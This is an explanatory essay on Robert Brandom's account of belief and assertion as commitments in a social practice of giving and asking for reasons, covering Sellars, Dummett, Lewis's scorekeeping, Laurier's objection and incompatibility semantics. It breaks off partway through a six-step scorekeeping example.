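# Robert Brandom's account of belief, desire and intention as commitments in a social practice of giving and asking for reasons

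## What gives a belief its content: the question before 1983

Robert Brandom (born 1950) is an American philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, best known for a social theory of what it is to believe, intend or want something. On his account, a person believes that it is raining by holding a certain position in a practice where people make claims, ask one another for reasons and keep track of what each of them is committed to. Brandom published a first part of the theory in a 1983 article on assertion, and the full version in *Making It Explicit* (1994). The theory draws on an earlier, long-running debate about how words and states of mind get their meaning.

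When someone looks out of a window and comes to believe that it is raining, some state of that person is the belief that it is raining. What makes it that belief rather than the belief that it is snowing, or a headache, which is not about anything? Examining the person's brain does not obviously help, since a pattern of neurons is not labelled with what it is about. Behaviour helps a little, since the person may pick up an umbrella. But people also pick up umbrellas because they expect rain later or because they promised to return one to a friend.

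Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions *propositional attitudes*. Each joins an attitude (believing, wanting, intending) to a proposition, the sort of thing a that-clause states. The proposition is the attitude's *content*. Two people can share a content, and one can hope for what the other fears. *Thought and Language* recounts how the German logician Gottlob Frege insisted on this point in the 1890s by separating the "objective content" of thinking, which several thinkers can share, from the "subjective performance", which belongs to one thinker at one time. *Intentionality* is the wider name for being about something, and has no special tie to intending to act.

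Sentences have intentionality too, but they seem to get it from people. A row of ink marks means that it is raining only because people write and read it that way, so its intentionality is *derivative*, meaning that it depends on an outside interpreter. Not all intentionality can be derivative, because if the reader's own thoughts had content only when another interpreter read them, that interpreter would need another, and so on without end. Something must have *original* intentionality, which does not depend on an outside interpreter. The American philosopher John Searle, in *Intentionality* (1983), located it in the individual mind, which he took to be the source of speech's content, whereas Brandom locates it in what the members of a community do with one another.

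### Representation or inference

Theories of content disagree about whether representation or inference is basic. Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, traces the disagreement to the seventeenth century. Descartes treated representing as something minds simply do and did not explain it further. Hume likewise took the contents of individual ideas for granted, and then worried about how they could justify an inference from past to future. On this view, a belief first represents rain, and that determines which inferences are good. Spinoza and Leibniz, as Brandom reads them, held instead that a state represents something to its subject because of the inferences in which it is a premise or conclusion. Brandom calls this second approach *inferentialism*.

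More philosophers have started from representation. Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan, three American philosophers of mind, looked for a simple kind of representation that people share with other animals, and hoped to use it to explain human belief. In the simplest version, a state is about whatever reliably causes it. This idea is appealing because natural science can study causes, but it has difficulty explaining error. A neighbour's sprinkler splashing the window will sometimes cause the same state that rain causes. If the state is about whatever causes it, then its content is "rain or sprinkler", and someone who takes the sprinkler for rain has made no mistake. To solve this problem, Dretske appealed to the period in which the creature learned the response, and Millikan to the biological function of the state. Philosophers still dispute whether either solution works.

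A theory can also start from truth without starting from links between words and things. Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, gave the meaning of a sentence by stating its truth conditions. As Gauker (2025) summarises the view in *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, these conditions should follow from a general theory of truth for the language. Frege's later work also puts truth first, but Brandom goes back to the earlier *Begriffsschrift* (1879), the book that founded modern logic. There Frege compares "the Greeks defeated the Persians at Plataea" with "the Persians were defeated by the Greeks at Plataea". The two differ in emphasis, but whatever follows from one, together with other premises, also follows from the other with the same premises. Frege called what they share their *conceptual content*. On this definition, two claims have the same conceptual content if swapping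 one for the other never turns a good inference into a bad one.

### The parrot and the reporter

Inferentialism looks least promising for beliefs that people don't reach by inference. Someone who sees a red ball and says "that's red", for example, hasn't reasoned their way to that belief. Brandom addresses this difficulty by asking what the difference is between a parrot that reliably says "Raawk, that's red" when red things are present and a human being who makes the same noise in the same circumstances. He uses this example so often that Wanderer opens *Parrots*, a study of Brandom, with it.

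The parrot and the human both respond reliably, so reliability cannot be the difference between them. A thermostat that turns on the furnace at 60 degrees is also reliable. Brandom points out that even a lump of iron reliably sorts its surroundings into two kinds, by rusting in one and not in the other. It is true that the human is aware of the colour, or understands the word, but saying so explains nothing. Brandom takes a better answer from Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989), an American philosopher who also taught at Pittsburgh and whose "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956) is the main source of the approach. Sellars's answer is that the human's response has a place in reasoning. "That's red" follows from "that's scarlet", entails "that's coloured", and rules out "that's green". A listener can ask how the speaker knows, or can conclude that the tomato is ripe. The parrot doesn't treat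 its squawk as following from anything or leading to anything.

On this view, observation has two layers, which Brandom distinguishes in *Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*. The first is the reliable response, which people share with parrots and instruments and which physics and biology can describe. The second is the response's role in reasoning, and only this makes it a belief. Brandom marks the difference by separating *sentience*, the capacity to feel and be aware as an animal is, from *sapience*, the capacity to use concepts and reasons. A parrot is sentient but not sapient, and a thermostat is neither.

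It follows that nobody can have just one concept, since having the concept *red* partly consists in knowing how it relates to *coloured*, *green* and *scarlet*. A language also couldn't consist entirely of observation reports, because a report that supports no conclusion is only a response to a stimulus.

The parrot example shows convincingly that responding reliably is not enough for belief, but it does not establish Brandom's further conclusion that inference is what is missing. A defender of representation can agree about the parrot and hold that it lacks the right sort of inner representation. The case for inference therefore depends on how well one can explain which inferences matter and how they determine a belief's content.

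### Which inferences, and what they settle

Logic alone does not supply the inferences that give a belief its content. "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton, so Princeton is east of Pittsburgh" is a good inference because of what "west" and "east" mean. Sellars used the term *material inferences* for inferences that are good because of what their non-logical words mean. Another of Brandom's examples is "Lightning now, so thunder soon". In "Inference and Meaning" (1953), Sellars attacked as a "received dogma" the usual view that such inferences are just abbreviated formal ones. On that view, someone who says "It is raining, therefore the streets will be wet" has left out the premise "If it is raining, the streets will be wet", and restoring it makes the argument valid by its logical form. Sellars listed six possible attitudes to the matter, ranging from his own, that material rules are as essential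 to meaning as the rules of logic, to the view that the supposed inferences are mere habits of association with "stolen 'therefores'".

Brandom gives three reasons for following him. The first is that the missing premise isn't needed to explain how a child reasons. The only evidence that a child silently accepts the conditional about rain and streets is that the child infers wet streets from rain, and an ability to make that inference explains the evidence equally well. The second is a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. If every good inference needs a premise that licenses it, then the step from "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the streets will be wet" to "the streets will be wet" needs a further premise saying that this step is good, and that premise needs another. At some point a person must treat an inference as good without adding a premise.

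The third reason is that one can define formal validity in terms of material goodness, but not the reverse. An inference is good in virtue of its logical form if it is good and stays good however one replaces its nonlogical words. "It is raining; if it is raining, the streets will be wet; so the streets will be wet" stays good under every such replacement. The inference about Pittsburgh does not, since replacing "east" with "north" makes it bad. Holding theological words fixed instead would pick out inferences good in virtue of their theological form. Logic then has a more modest role than on the usual view. Speakers can treat the step from rain to wet streets as good before their language has the word "if", and the word lets them state that the step is good and argue about it.

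To explain how inferences make up a content, Brandom borrows a model from the Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett. The model generalises a technique that the logician Gerhard Gentzen used in the 1930s to define words such as "and". Under one rule, which gives the grounds for using the word, anyone committed to *p* and committed to *q* is committed to "*p* and *q*". Under another, which gives the results of using it, anyone committed to "*p* and *q*" is committed to *p* and to *q*. Dummett, in *Frege's Philosophy of Language* (1973), applied this pattern to sentences of every sort. On his account, to understand a sentence is to know the *circumstances* in which one may properly assert it and the *consequences* of accepting it. For "it is raining", drops on the window are among the circumstances and wet streets are among the consequences. Brandom adds that anyone who uses a sentence implicitly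 endorses the inference from its circumstances to its consequences.

On Brandom's account, understanding a concept requires knowing both when it applies and what follows from applying it. He imagines an infallible "gleeb" detector, whose owner could sort the gleeb things from the rest and still have no idea what calling something gleeb says about it. He also supposes that "foresee" is used so that a speaker may assert "I will write a book about Hegel" exactly when they may assert "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel". "If I will write the book, then I will write it" must be true, but "If I foresee that I will write the book, then I will write it" may be false, because a bus may hit the author first. The two original sentences therefore differ in content even though they can be asserted in the same circumstances, and theories that equate meaning with a method of verification miss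 the difference. Knowing only the consequences is not enough either. A recruit who knows that soldiers who are AWOL are liable to arrest, but has no idea what makes a soldier AWOL, does not have the concept. Understanding comes in degrees on this model, and a metallurgist understands "tellurium" more fully than most people who can use the word.

### Thought first or speech first

These examples are all sentences, but the question was about belief. Philosophers also disagree about whether an account of speech can explain belief, and the more popular view has been that speech should be explained in terms of thought. The British philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic version of this view in "Meaning" (1957). On his account, a speaker who means that it is raining must intend the hearer to believe that it is raining, to recognise that intention, and to have that recognition as part of the reason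 for the belief. David Lewis extended the idea from single utterances to whole languages in "Languages and Language" (1975). For Lewis, a community speaks a language when its members by convention try to say only what is true in it and trust others to do the same. He explained conventions in turn by what people believe and prefer. Searle's book also explains speech in terms of thought. *Three Views of Language*, which argues for a larger role for public language, calls this individualist view the orthodoxy.

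Grice and Lewis explain speech by means of attitudes that already have content, so they need a separate account of where that content comes from. Robert Stalnaker tries to provide one in *Inquiry* (1984), which develops ideas he had published from the 1970s on. He contrasts two pictures. In the *linguistic picture*, thought resembles speech, and language is the model for explaining it. In the *pragmatic picture*, which Stalnaker defends, a thinker is first of all an agent, and beliefs and desires are whatever states explain the agent's actions. To believe that it is raining is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were raining and one's other beliefs were true. This account doesn't require a believer to have language, so a dog can have beliefs.

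The weakness is that the same action with the umbrella fits different pairs of belief and desire: the person may believe that it is raining and want to stay dry, or believe that it is sunny and have an odd desire to look foolish. Stalnaker therefore added a causal condition. For a state to be the belief that it is raining, the agent must, in favourable circumstances, be in that state because it is raining. This fixes the content but again raises the question of which circumstances count as favourable, which is closely related to the problem with the sprinkler.

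Sellars and Dummett give speech some priority over thought. Sellars told a story about a community whose members talk about public things but have no words for thoughts, until one of them, Jones, proposes that inner episodes resembling speech lie behind intelligent behaviour. The story is meant to show that people understand what a thought is by modelling it on a statement, even if thoughts cause statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* credits him with the first explicit functionalist treatment of intentional states, which identifies them by the role they play. Dummett was blunter, writing that judgment "is the interiorization of the external act of assertion". Davidson held that neither speech nor thought can be fully explained by the other.

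In *Articulating Reasons*, Brandom sides with Davidson in holding that neither claiming nor believing can be understood without the other. There can be beliefs that no one voices and assertions that no one believes, but a belief's content must be something a person could claim. This makes it hard to attribute beliefs to creatures without language, which is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a dog plainly believes that the cat is up the tree. Brandom starts from what separates concept users from other animals, and he concedes that theories that start there risk understating what the two have in common.

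### Judging as taking responsibility

Inferring takes more than uttering one sentence after another. A trainer could teach the parrot to add "that's coloured" every time it says "that's red". The bird would then utter a conclusion after a premise, but it would have inferred nothing, because it would only have acquired a second habit. The human reporter is also subject to a standard. Having said that the ball is red, the speaker *ought* to accept that it is coloured, and makes a mistake in denying it.

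Brandom traces this idea to Kant. In *Tales of the Mighty Dead*, he reads Kant as separating minds from the rest of nature by the kind of assessment that applies to them, whereas Descartes had separated them by the kind of thing they are. Judgments and actions can be correct or incorrect, and people are answerable for them in a way that iron is not answerable for rusting. Someone who judges that it is raining takes responsibility for that judgment being true.

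The thought also reverses a familiar order of explanation. On Brandom's reading, Kant explains concepts by their contribution to what a person can judge, and what a person can judge by what a person does in judging, namely taking responsibility. The familiar order starts with concepts such as "rain" and "now", then explains the judgment they compose, and finally the act of judging. A theory that adopts Kant's order has to explain what such responsibility consists in and who holds the thinker to it. Brandom's 1983 article begins with the public act of saying something aloud, such as that it is raining, to hearers who can ask for reasons and act on what they heard.

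## Asserting as taking on a commitment, 1983 to 1994

Brandom's *Asserting* (1983, reprinted in 2019) opens by asking what people are doing when they assert, claim or declare something. Philosophers before Frege had mostly treated this as a question about judgment. They thought that judging meant applying one idea to another in the mind, such as *larger than Mars* to Saturn, and that asserting meant voicing the result. Frege showed that this view is wrong, because someone who says "If Saturn is larger than Mars, then it is larger than Mercury" applies the same idea to Saturn without claiming that Saturn is larger than Mars. The words "Saturn is larger than Mars" must also mean the same thing inside the conditional as they do alone, or nobody could validly combine the two sentences to conclude that Saturn is larger than Mercury. So forming a thought differs from asserting it, and a theory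 of assertion has to explain what asserting adds.

Frege's answer was that to assert a sentence is to put it forward as true. Brandom accepts this but asks what putting a sentence forward as true amounts to. Frege later treated every assertion as a statement of identity. To assert that snow is white was to assert that "snow is white" names the same object as every other true sentence, an object he called the True. This leaves open what asserting an identity amounts to. Frege explained identity statements by the inferences they permit, since anyone who accepts that *a* is *b* may replace one name with the other. Brandom drops the theory about the True and keeps the appeal to inference. For him, to put a sentence forward as true is to offer it as something from which people may draw conclusions.

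Brandom reaches the same conclusion through a comparison with information theory. A roulette player who is told to bet on a number below five gets more information than one who is told to bet below eighteen, because the first message leaves fewer bets open. How much a message conveys depends on what the recipient may properly do next. An assertion permits its hearers to make further assertions.

### The licence and the duty that goes with it

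On this account, a person who says that it is raining gives the hearers an *inference licence*, which allows them to conclude that the streets will be wet and to tell someone else that it is raining. The licence extends only to a certain audience. When an actor on stage announces that the enemy is at the gates, the other characters may draw conclusions from the announcement, but the spectators may not.

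Brandom sees a difficulty here, because a licence is worth having only if it permits something that would otherwise not be allowed. A theatre ticket, for example, entitles its holder to a seat that other people may not take. If anyone may assert anything at any time, permission to assert is worthless. But if assertions need permission, the original speaker needed it too, and it isn't clear where that speaker got it.

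His solution is that the speaker takes on a duty as well as giving a permission. Someone who asserts that it is raining becomes responsible for justifying the claim, but only if someone properly challenges it. A speaker who cannot justify the claim can no longer give others that permission. Brandom points to an older use of "assert", meaning to champion or defend, which survives in Milton's wish to "assert Eternal Providence".

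Suppose Ann tells Ben that the last train leaves at eleven, and Ben tells Carl. If Carl doubts it, Ben can say that Ann told him instead of finding a timetable, and Carl should then take his doubts to Ann. But if Ann turns out to have been guessing, Ben can no longer refer people to her and has to justify the claim himself or withdraw it. Ann's assertion therefore supports Ben in two ways. He can refer doubters to Ann, who answers for the claim, and he can use the claim as a reason for further claims, such as that Carl should leave the party by half past ten. Brandom thinks this combination of personal authority and authority based on content is characteristic of assertion.

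People sometimes assert things without accepting a duty to justify them. A pope may speak *ex cathedra* on matters of faith, and a religious enthusiast may admit to having no reasons and still insist on the claim. Brandom calls these "bare assertions" and argues that they depend on the ordinary kind. The enthusiast offers a claim that others may rely on when they have to justify something, and that offer means something only among people who have to justify what they say. The argument shows that a community couldn't make only bare assertions, but not how much of what its members say they must be ready to justify. A critic could also still hold that the duty to give reasons is a result of asserting something rather than what asserting is.

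### Tickets, shillings and promises

Chapter 3 of *Making It Explicit* keeps this pairing of permission and duty but bases it on a general theory, which starts from two statuses a person can have. *Commitment* is being bound to a claim or a course of action, and answerable for it. *Entitlement* is having a right to such a commitment, or more broadly a right to do something. Brandom calls both *normative* (or "deontic") *statuses* and distinguishes them from *normative attitudes*, the attitudes of taking someone to have such a status. He introduces these ideas with examples from outside assertion.

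A theatre ticket entitles its holder to go in but doesn't commit them to doing so. Brandom explains this entitlement by looking at what the doorkeeper does. The doorkeeper treats people with tickets as entitled by letting them in, and people without tickets as not entitled by turning them away. If the doorkeeper mistakenly turns away someone with a valid ticket, that person is still entitled to enter, so a person's status can differ from the doorkeeper's attitude toward them.

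Accepting the queen's shilling is an example of taking on a commitment. In eighteenth-century Britain, a man who accepted this coin from a recruiting officer had thereby enlisted. Accepting it served as a signature for people who often could not write, and unscrupulous recruiters pressed the coin on men too drunk to know what they were accepting. These men woke up committed to military service, though they had never decided to serve. Their acceptance entitled the authorities to treat them as soldiers, and to court-martial them if they ran away. This entitlement made the act a commitment, whatever the recruit had in mind.

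A promise involves both a commitment and an entitlement. Someone who promises a friend a lift to the airport takes on a commitment to drive and entitles the friend to count on it, for instance by not booking a taxi. An assertion also commits the speaker and entitles others, but it entitles them to use what the speaker said as a premise rather than to rely on something the speaker will do.

Brandom uses three verbs to describe what people do with these statuses. To *attribute* a commitment to someone is to treat that person as committed. To *undertake* a commitment is to do something that entitles others to attribute it, as the recruit did by taking the coin. To *acknowledge* a commitment is to attribute it to oneself. Brandom takes attributing as basic and defines undertaking in terms of it.

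Brandom starts with attributing a commitment rather than undertaking one, which reverses the order most people would expect. An account that began with the person who makes the commitment would naturally treat committing oneself as an inner resolution to be bound, which other people then find out about. But such a resolution is a thought with a content, that one is hereby bound to do such and such, and the theory is supposed to explain how thoughts get their contents. Attributing is a better starting point because people can do it in practice, by opening a door or convening a court-martial, before anyone has a word for "commitment". For the same reason, Brandom holds that there were no commitments until people began to treat one another as having them.

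The definition also separates the commitments a person has undertaken from those the person acknowledges. Someone who says that the ball is scarlet has undertaken a commitment to its being coloured, because hearers are now entitled to treat the speaker as committed to that. This holds even if the speaker has never thought about it and would deny it when asked.

Brandom defines undertaking a commitment by what others are *entitled* to attribute, so his account of commitment still relies on norms. He doesn't claim otherwise, and philosophers have argued ever since about whether norms can rest on attitudes at all. He changed his mind about whose attitudes matter. In 1983 he wrote that the appropriateness of an inference consists entirely in what the community is willing to approve. In 1994 he objected that only the members of a community approve or disapprove of anything, and he had each participant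 attribute commitments and entitlements from their own point of view.

### Answering a challenge

In the 1994 account, a speaker who says that it is raining and is challenged can show entitlement in three ways. The speaker can give a reason, such as that people are coming in with wet umbrellas. Giving this reason is itself an assertion, with its own licence and duty. The speaker can also defer to another person, as Ben deferred to Ann, or appeal to being a reliable observer who is standing at the window.

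The 1983 article did not settle how observation fits into its account. Brandom suggested in a footnote that an observer who answers a challenge with "Look for yourself" is passing the duty of justification to the world, as though the world made assertions that nobody could ask it to defend. He called this reading of reports idiosyncratic and added that nothing else in his account depended on it. *Making It Explicit* explains the observer's authority by what hearers do. A hearer who takes someone to be reliable about the weather is prepared to infer that it is raining from that person's saying so. The observer doesn't have to make this inference, and may not know how the reliability works, but someone has to be in a position to make it.

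Reasons and testimony on their own seem to lead to a regress. If each reason is a further assertion, a challenger can ask for a reason for it, and then for a reason for that. Deferring to others doesn't help, because testimony only passes on an entitlement that somebody already had. If speakers had to earn every entitlement before they could use it, nobody would be entitled to anything.

Brandom thinks speakers can be entitled to an assertion without first justifying it. In 1983 he took from Wittgenstein the point that people treat an assertion as in order until someone raises a specific question about it. In his 1994 book he develops this into what he calls a *default and challenge* structure. People who say "I have ten fingers" or "There have been black dogs" count as entitled to those claims by default. A challenge can remove that entitlement, but the challenge may itself need justifying.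 The plainest way to challenge a claim is to assert something incompatible with it, such as "It can't be raining, the ground is dry", and the challenger then has a claim to defend too. For observations, Brandom thinks a challenger ordinarily needs some special reason to suspect a mistake, such as bad light or hidden mirrors.

A child who replies "Why?" to every answer therefore does not take away anyone's entitlement. Nothing determines in advance where a chain of reasons must stop. In practice it can stop at many places, and people trace an entitlement back to its source only when a real conflict gives them reason to.

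Default entitlement is a good answer to the worry that giving reasons could never get started, but a weaker answer to a sceptic who wants to know whether the claims people accept by default are likely to be true. If a community treats "The earth is flat" as needing no defence, its members are entitled by default to assert it. Brandom can reply that anyone with evidence against the claim can still challenge it. But others must treat the challenger as entitled to make the challenge, so the default may protect a shared mistake for a long time.

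### What an unentitled speaker loses

When people *sanction* someone, they can show that they take that person to have broken a norm. Brandom uses the word broadly, for any kind of reward or punishment. To distinguish two kinds of sanction, he imagines a community where nobody may enter a certain hut without showing a leaf from a particular tree. The members might beat anyone who enters without one. This is an *external* sanction, because an observer could describe the beating without mentioning any norm. Or they might forbid the offender to attend the weekly festival. This is an *internal* sanction, because it consists in a change to what the offender is entitled to do. It is a penalty in this sense even for someone who would not have gone to the festival anyway.

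The basic penalty for an assertion without entitlement is internal to the practice of asserting, unlike a fine. When Ann cannot back up what she said about the train, nobody may rely on her claim or cite it any longer. If this happens often enough, her friends will stop treating what she says about trains as a reason to believe anything, as the villagers did with the boy who cried wolf. In an extreme case, people may stop counting a speaker as making claims at all, just as someone who keeps breaking promises loses the ability to make promises that others will accept.

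Brandom uses the internal sanction to say what a lack of entitlement consists in, not to explain what deters people from making groundless claims. So although it may seem a weak penalty, since a speaker who doesn't care about being believed has nothing to fear from it, that is no objection to his account. An internal sanction also suits his purpose better than a beating, because pain can train even an animal to stay out of a hut, while only someone who takes part in a practice of making claims can lose the standing to have others rely on their claims. But this explains one normative status by another, so an internal sanction cannot show anyone outside the practice how norms arise.

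### Laurier's objection

Daniel Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that Brandom has not explained commitment and entitlement well enough to build a theory of content on them. Laurier begins with Brandom's remark that the two correspond to obligation and permission, the traditional basic notions in the logic of norms. Philosophers usually define each of these in terms of the other, so that a person is obliged to do something if they are not permitted to refrain from it. Brandom suggests that commitment and entitlement are related in the same way.

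Laurier shows that commitment and entitlement are not related as obligation and permission are. Anyone who is obliged to pay a tax is permitted to pay it, so obligation implies permission. Commitment doesn't imply entitlement, because someone can claim that it is raining, and so be committed to the claim, without being entitled to it. Defining commitment to an act as having no entitlement to refrain from it also gives the wrong result when commitments conflict. Suppose someone has promised one friend to attend a wedding and another friend to stay away from it. Under this definition, the first promise would remove the entitlement to stay away and the second would remove the entitlement to attend, so the person would not be entitled to keep either promise. But Laurier notes that Brandom explicitly allows for people who have incompatible commitments and are entitled to act on one of them.

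Brandom says little in defence of the analogy and would do better to drop it, since he has little need of it. He explains in the same passage that he avoids the words "obligation" and "permission" because they suggest a superior giving orders to subordinates, and he wants statuses that equals can give one another. His account of assertion never uses the proposed definition and is incompatible with it, because challenges would have no point if everyone committed to a claim were automatically entitled to it.

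Laurier's other main criticism is more serious, because it questions whether commitment is a normative notion at all. Someone who has announced a plan to kill a neighbour is in some sense committed to doing it, but has no reason to do it, so it is hard to say in what sense the killing would be "appropriate". In Brandom's account of inference, the step from "the sky is red" to "the sky is not blue" *preserves commitment*, which means that nobody can be committed to the premise without being committed to the conclusion. Laurier points out that this describes a necessity and not a norm. Being committed to the premise but not the conclusion cannot be irrational, because it is impossible. It would be irrational, though, to acknowledge that the sky is red and refuse to acknowledge that it isn't blue.

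Laurier concludes from this that the norms of inference govern acknowledgements, and that it is hard to see what role the status of commitment still has. He adds that people don't offer their commitments as reasons. Someone who reasons that the sky is red, so it isn't blue, is citing the colour of the sky. "I am committed to the sky's being red, so it is not blue" is a bad inference. Laurier would therefore start with relations of rationality, in which acknowledging one claim *rationally requires* acknowledging another, and would explain inference by those. This would be a serious problem for Brandom, because acknowledging something is an intentional act, and if acknowledgements come first, statuses cannot explain them.

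Two statuses can be necessarily connected and still be normative. Anyone who owes a bank a thousand pounds necessarily owes it at least a hundred, but owing money is a normative status because it settles what the borrower ought to pay and what the bank may demand. Commitment to a claim is similar. Once a speaker has said that the sky is red, hearers may hold the speaker to its not being blue and object if the speaker later says that it is. Brandom built this into his account by defining the undertaking of a commitment in terms of what others are entitled to attribute.

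The status also covers commitments that a speaker has not acknowledged. People often fail to see what follows from their claims, and a critic can still tell them, "You are committed to that, whether you like it or not." Laurier himself doubts that people are irrational when they overlook a remote consequence of what they have said. If they aren't irrational, the rationality of acknowledgements doesn't account for everything that critics hold speakers to, and a notion like Brandom's is still needed.

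The 1983 article also suggests a reply about the neighbour. In that article, a speaker who asserts a claim must justify it if challenged, and should stop relying on it if they cannot. This commitment need not give the speaker a reason to believe the claim. If the same holds for plans, the person who announced the killing ought to give up the plan, since no one could justify it. That requirement is a norm even though nobody has any reason to carry out the plan.

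Laurier's objection about entitlement is stronger. Brandom uses "entitlement" both for having some reason and for having enough. If a match is dry, that is a reason to think it will light when struck, and if it is also extremely cold, that is a reason to think it won't. Someone who rightly accepts both facts has some reason for each conclusion but cannot have sufficient reason for both. Default and challenge helps a little, since a person may count as entitled to say that the match will light until someone mentions the cold. But this explains only when an entitlement comes into question, not how to weigh the two facts once both are known.

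Laurier thinks that once that ambiguity is removed, there is no need for a separate category of commitment-preserving inference, because these would just be the inferences in which sufficient reason for the premise brings sufficient reason for the conclusion. His description may pick out the same inferences, but it leaves out that people can be committed to the consequences of claims they have no right to make. A liar who says that the sky is red has no right to that claim, so it gives no right to any conclusion drawn from it, but hearers can still hold the liar to the conclusion that the sky is not blue.

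Two of Laurier's complaints remain. The first is that *Making It Explicit* constantly uses the notion of a reason without officially defining it. Brandom explains that to *give* a reason is to make one assertion in order to show entitlement to another, but this presupposes that some assertions support others. The second complaint concerns acknowledgement. A doorkeeper can treat someone as entitled to enter without having any theory of content, whereas acknowledging that the sky is red differs from acknowledging that it is blue only in content. To avoid assuming what he set out to explain, Brandom must locate this difference in what people go on to do, including which further claims they hold one another to and which they rule out. He describes that activity as a kind of scorekeeping.

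## Keeping score of commitments: the 1994 model at work

Brandom took the idea of scorekeeping from David Lewis, who compared conversation with baseball in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). At any point in a baseball game, the score consists of seven numbers: each team's runs, the inning, the half of the inning, and the current strikes, balls and outs. Some rules determine how the players' actions change these numbers, and others determine which play is correct at a given score. For example, a batter may do things after two strikes that he may not do after three.

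Lewis argued that conversations also have a score. It includes what the speakers take for granted and which cat "the cat" currently refers to. What people say changes the score, and the score affects what they can properly say next. In baseball, a batter who walks to first base after three balls has made a mistake, because he needs four. But someone who says "All Fred's children are asleep" to people who didn't know that Fred had children has usually done nothing wrong. Unless a listener objects, everyone starts taking it for granted that Fred has children. Lewis called this *accommodation*.

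In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom keeps Lewis's idea that a speech act matters because of the difference it makes to the score, but he changes what the score consists of and who keeps it. Lewis's model has a single score for the whole conversation, whereas in Brandom's each participant keeps track of what everyone, including themselves, is committed and entitled to. In a conversation between three people, each keeps three scores, which makes nine in all.

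These scores can differ, and none of them is official. If Ben has forgotten his earlier remark, then by his own score he is committed only to Wulf's being a dog, while by Ana's he is committed to both claims. No one here can settle the dispute as an umpire could in baseball. If Cal took Ana's side, their two scores would agree, but neither would become official.

Lewis had considered defining a score as what scorekeepers record, including what many people have in their heads to the extent that they agree. He adopted a version of this idea for conversation, in which the score is whatever the speakers' "mental scoreboards" register, and a mental scoreboard is whatever state of mind changes in the way the rules describe. He left open what these states are because he found it hard to describe them without circularity.

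Brandom has more reason than Lewis to worry about the circle. If Ana's scoreboard consisted of beliefs about Ben, he would be explaining the content of beliefs through other beliefs. He therefore treats scorekeeping as something Ana does. She relies on what Ben tells her, objects when he contradicts himself, and stops repeating his claims when he cannot defend them. This avoids the circle only if Ana can do these things without already having beliefs about what Ben has said.

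Default entitlement is the good standing a claim has until someone challenges it. It works rather like accommodation. In both cases a remark becomes acceptable because someone made it and nobody objected. But the default does not cover a claim that conflicts with what the speaker has already said, as Ben's does.

Lewis's shared score and Brandom's individual ones may also be compatible. Antonsen's *Scorekeeping* (2018) models a conversational score on which a speaker who asserts something both proposes that everyone take it for granted and undertakes a commitment to it. The commitment remains even if the proposal is rejected. If Ben asserts that Wulf is a dog and Cal refuses to accept it, the group doesn't take it for granted, but Ben is still committed to it.

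### Three relations between claims

To keep score on Ben, Ana has to know what else he commits himself to, or loses the right to, when he makes a claim. Brandom describes these consequences with three relations, and holds that a claim's content is its role in all three.

An inference is *commitment-preserving* when anyone committed to its premises is thereby committed to its conclusion. For example, anyone committed to Wulf's being a dog is also committed to his being a mammal. Brandom regards commitment-preserving inference as a broader version of deductive inference that includes material inferences.

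An inference is *entitlement-preserving* when entitlement to the premises gives defeasible entitlement to the conclusion. For example, someone entitled to say that Wulf is a dog is entitled to conclude that Wulf likes walks. They are not committed to that conclusion, and they lose their entitlement to it if they learn that Wulf is old and has sore hips. Entitlement-preserving inference is a broader version of inductive inference.

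Two claims are *incompatible* when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. "Wulf is a dog" and "Wulf is a cat" are incompatible. Ben can still be committed to both, but he then has no right to either. Ana has to track commitments to record that Ben has made both claims, and entitlements to record that nobody has a right to both.

### Working out what a claim entails

Incompatibility can also define a kind of entailment. One claim *incompatibility-entails* another when everything incompatible with the second is also incompatible with the first. This definition applies even to speakers who do not yet have logical vocabulary such as "if" or "not".

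Take a language with five sentences about Wulf, shortened here to one word each.

| Claim | Incompatible with |
|---|---|
| dog | cat, fish, reptile |
| cat | dog, fish, reptile |
| mammal | fish, reptile |
| fish | dog, cat, mammal, reptile |
| reptile | dog, cat, mammal, fish |

"Mammal" excludes "fish" and "reptile". "Dog" excludes these and "cat". Everything incompatible with "mammal" is therefore incompatible with "dog", so "dog" entails "mammal". "Cat" entails "mammal" for the same reason. "Mammal" does not entail "dog", because "cat" is incompatible with "dog" but not with "mammal". The list contains no other entailments between different claims.

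This result fits the way Ana keeps score. Ben's commitment to "dog" already removes his entitlement to "fish" and "reptile". Adding "mammal" removes no further entitlements, because it rules out only those same two claims.

Brandom's general definition applies to sets of sentences, since some claims conflict only in combination. "The meeting is today", "Today is Monday" and "The meeting is on a Tuesday" cannot all be true, though any two of them can. Fermüller and Hafner (2022), in *Revisiting Brandom's Incompatibility Semantics*, also describe entailment in terms of compatibility, so that premises entail a conclusion when every set of sentences compatible with the premises is also compatible with the conclusion.

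The definition gives sensible results only if the language has enough sentences. If "Wulf is a cat" were missing, "dog" and "mammal" would exclude exactly the same claims, so "mammal" would entail "dog". Adding "Wulf is hungry" to the original five sentences causes a different problem. It excludes none of them, so every one of them entails it. Adding "Wulf has just eaten his fill" solves this, because it is incompatible with Wulf's being hungry but not with his being a dog. Natural languages have plenty of such sentences. Still, on this definition a new sentence can change what the old ones entail, even if the incompatibilities among the old ones stay the same.

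### Ana updates her score

Brandom describes how a scorekeeper should respond when someone makes an assertion. When Ben says "Wulf is a dog", Ana goes through six steps.

1. She adds "Wulf is a dog" to the claims that Ben is committed to.
2. She adds whatever follows from it by commitment-preserving inference, using Ben's other commitments as further premises where they are relevant. "Wulf is a mammal" is already on her list because it followed from "Wulf is a cat".
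3. She removes the entitlements that Ben's commitments now rule out. Since "dog" and "cat" are incompatible, he loses his entitlement to "cat". He also loses anything that depended on it, such as the right to conclude that Wulf catches mice.
4. She extends the entitlements that remain. Whatever Ben is still entitled to may entitle him to further claims, provided that nothing he is committed to is incompatible with them. In this case he has no entitlements about Wulf left to extend.
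5. She assesses whether Ben is entitled to the new claim. Normally she would count him as entitled by default. Here she cannot, because he is still committed to Wulf's being a cat.
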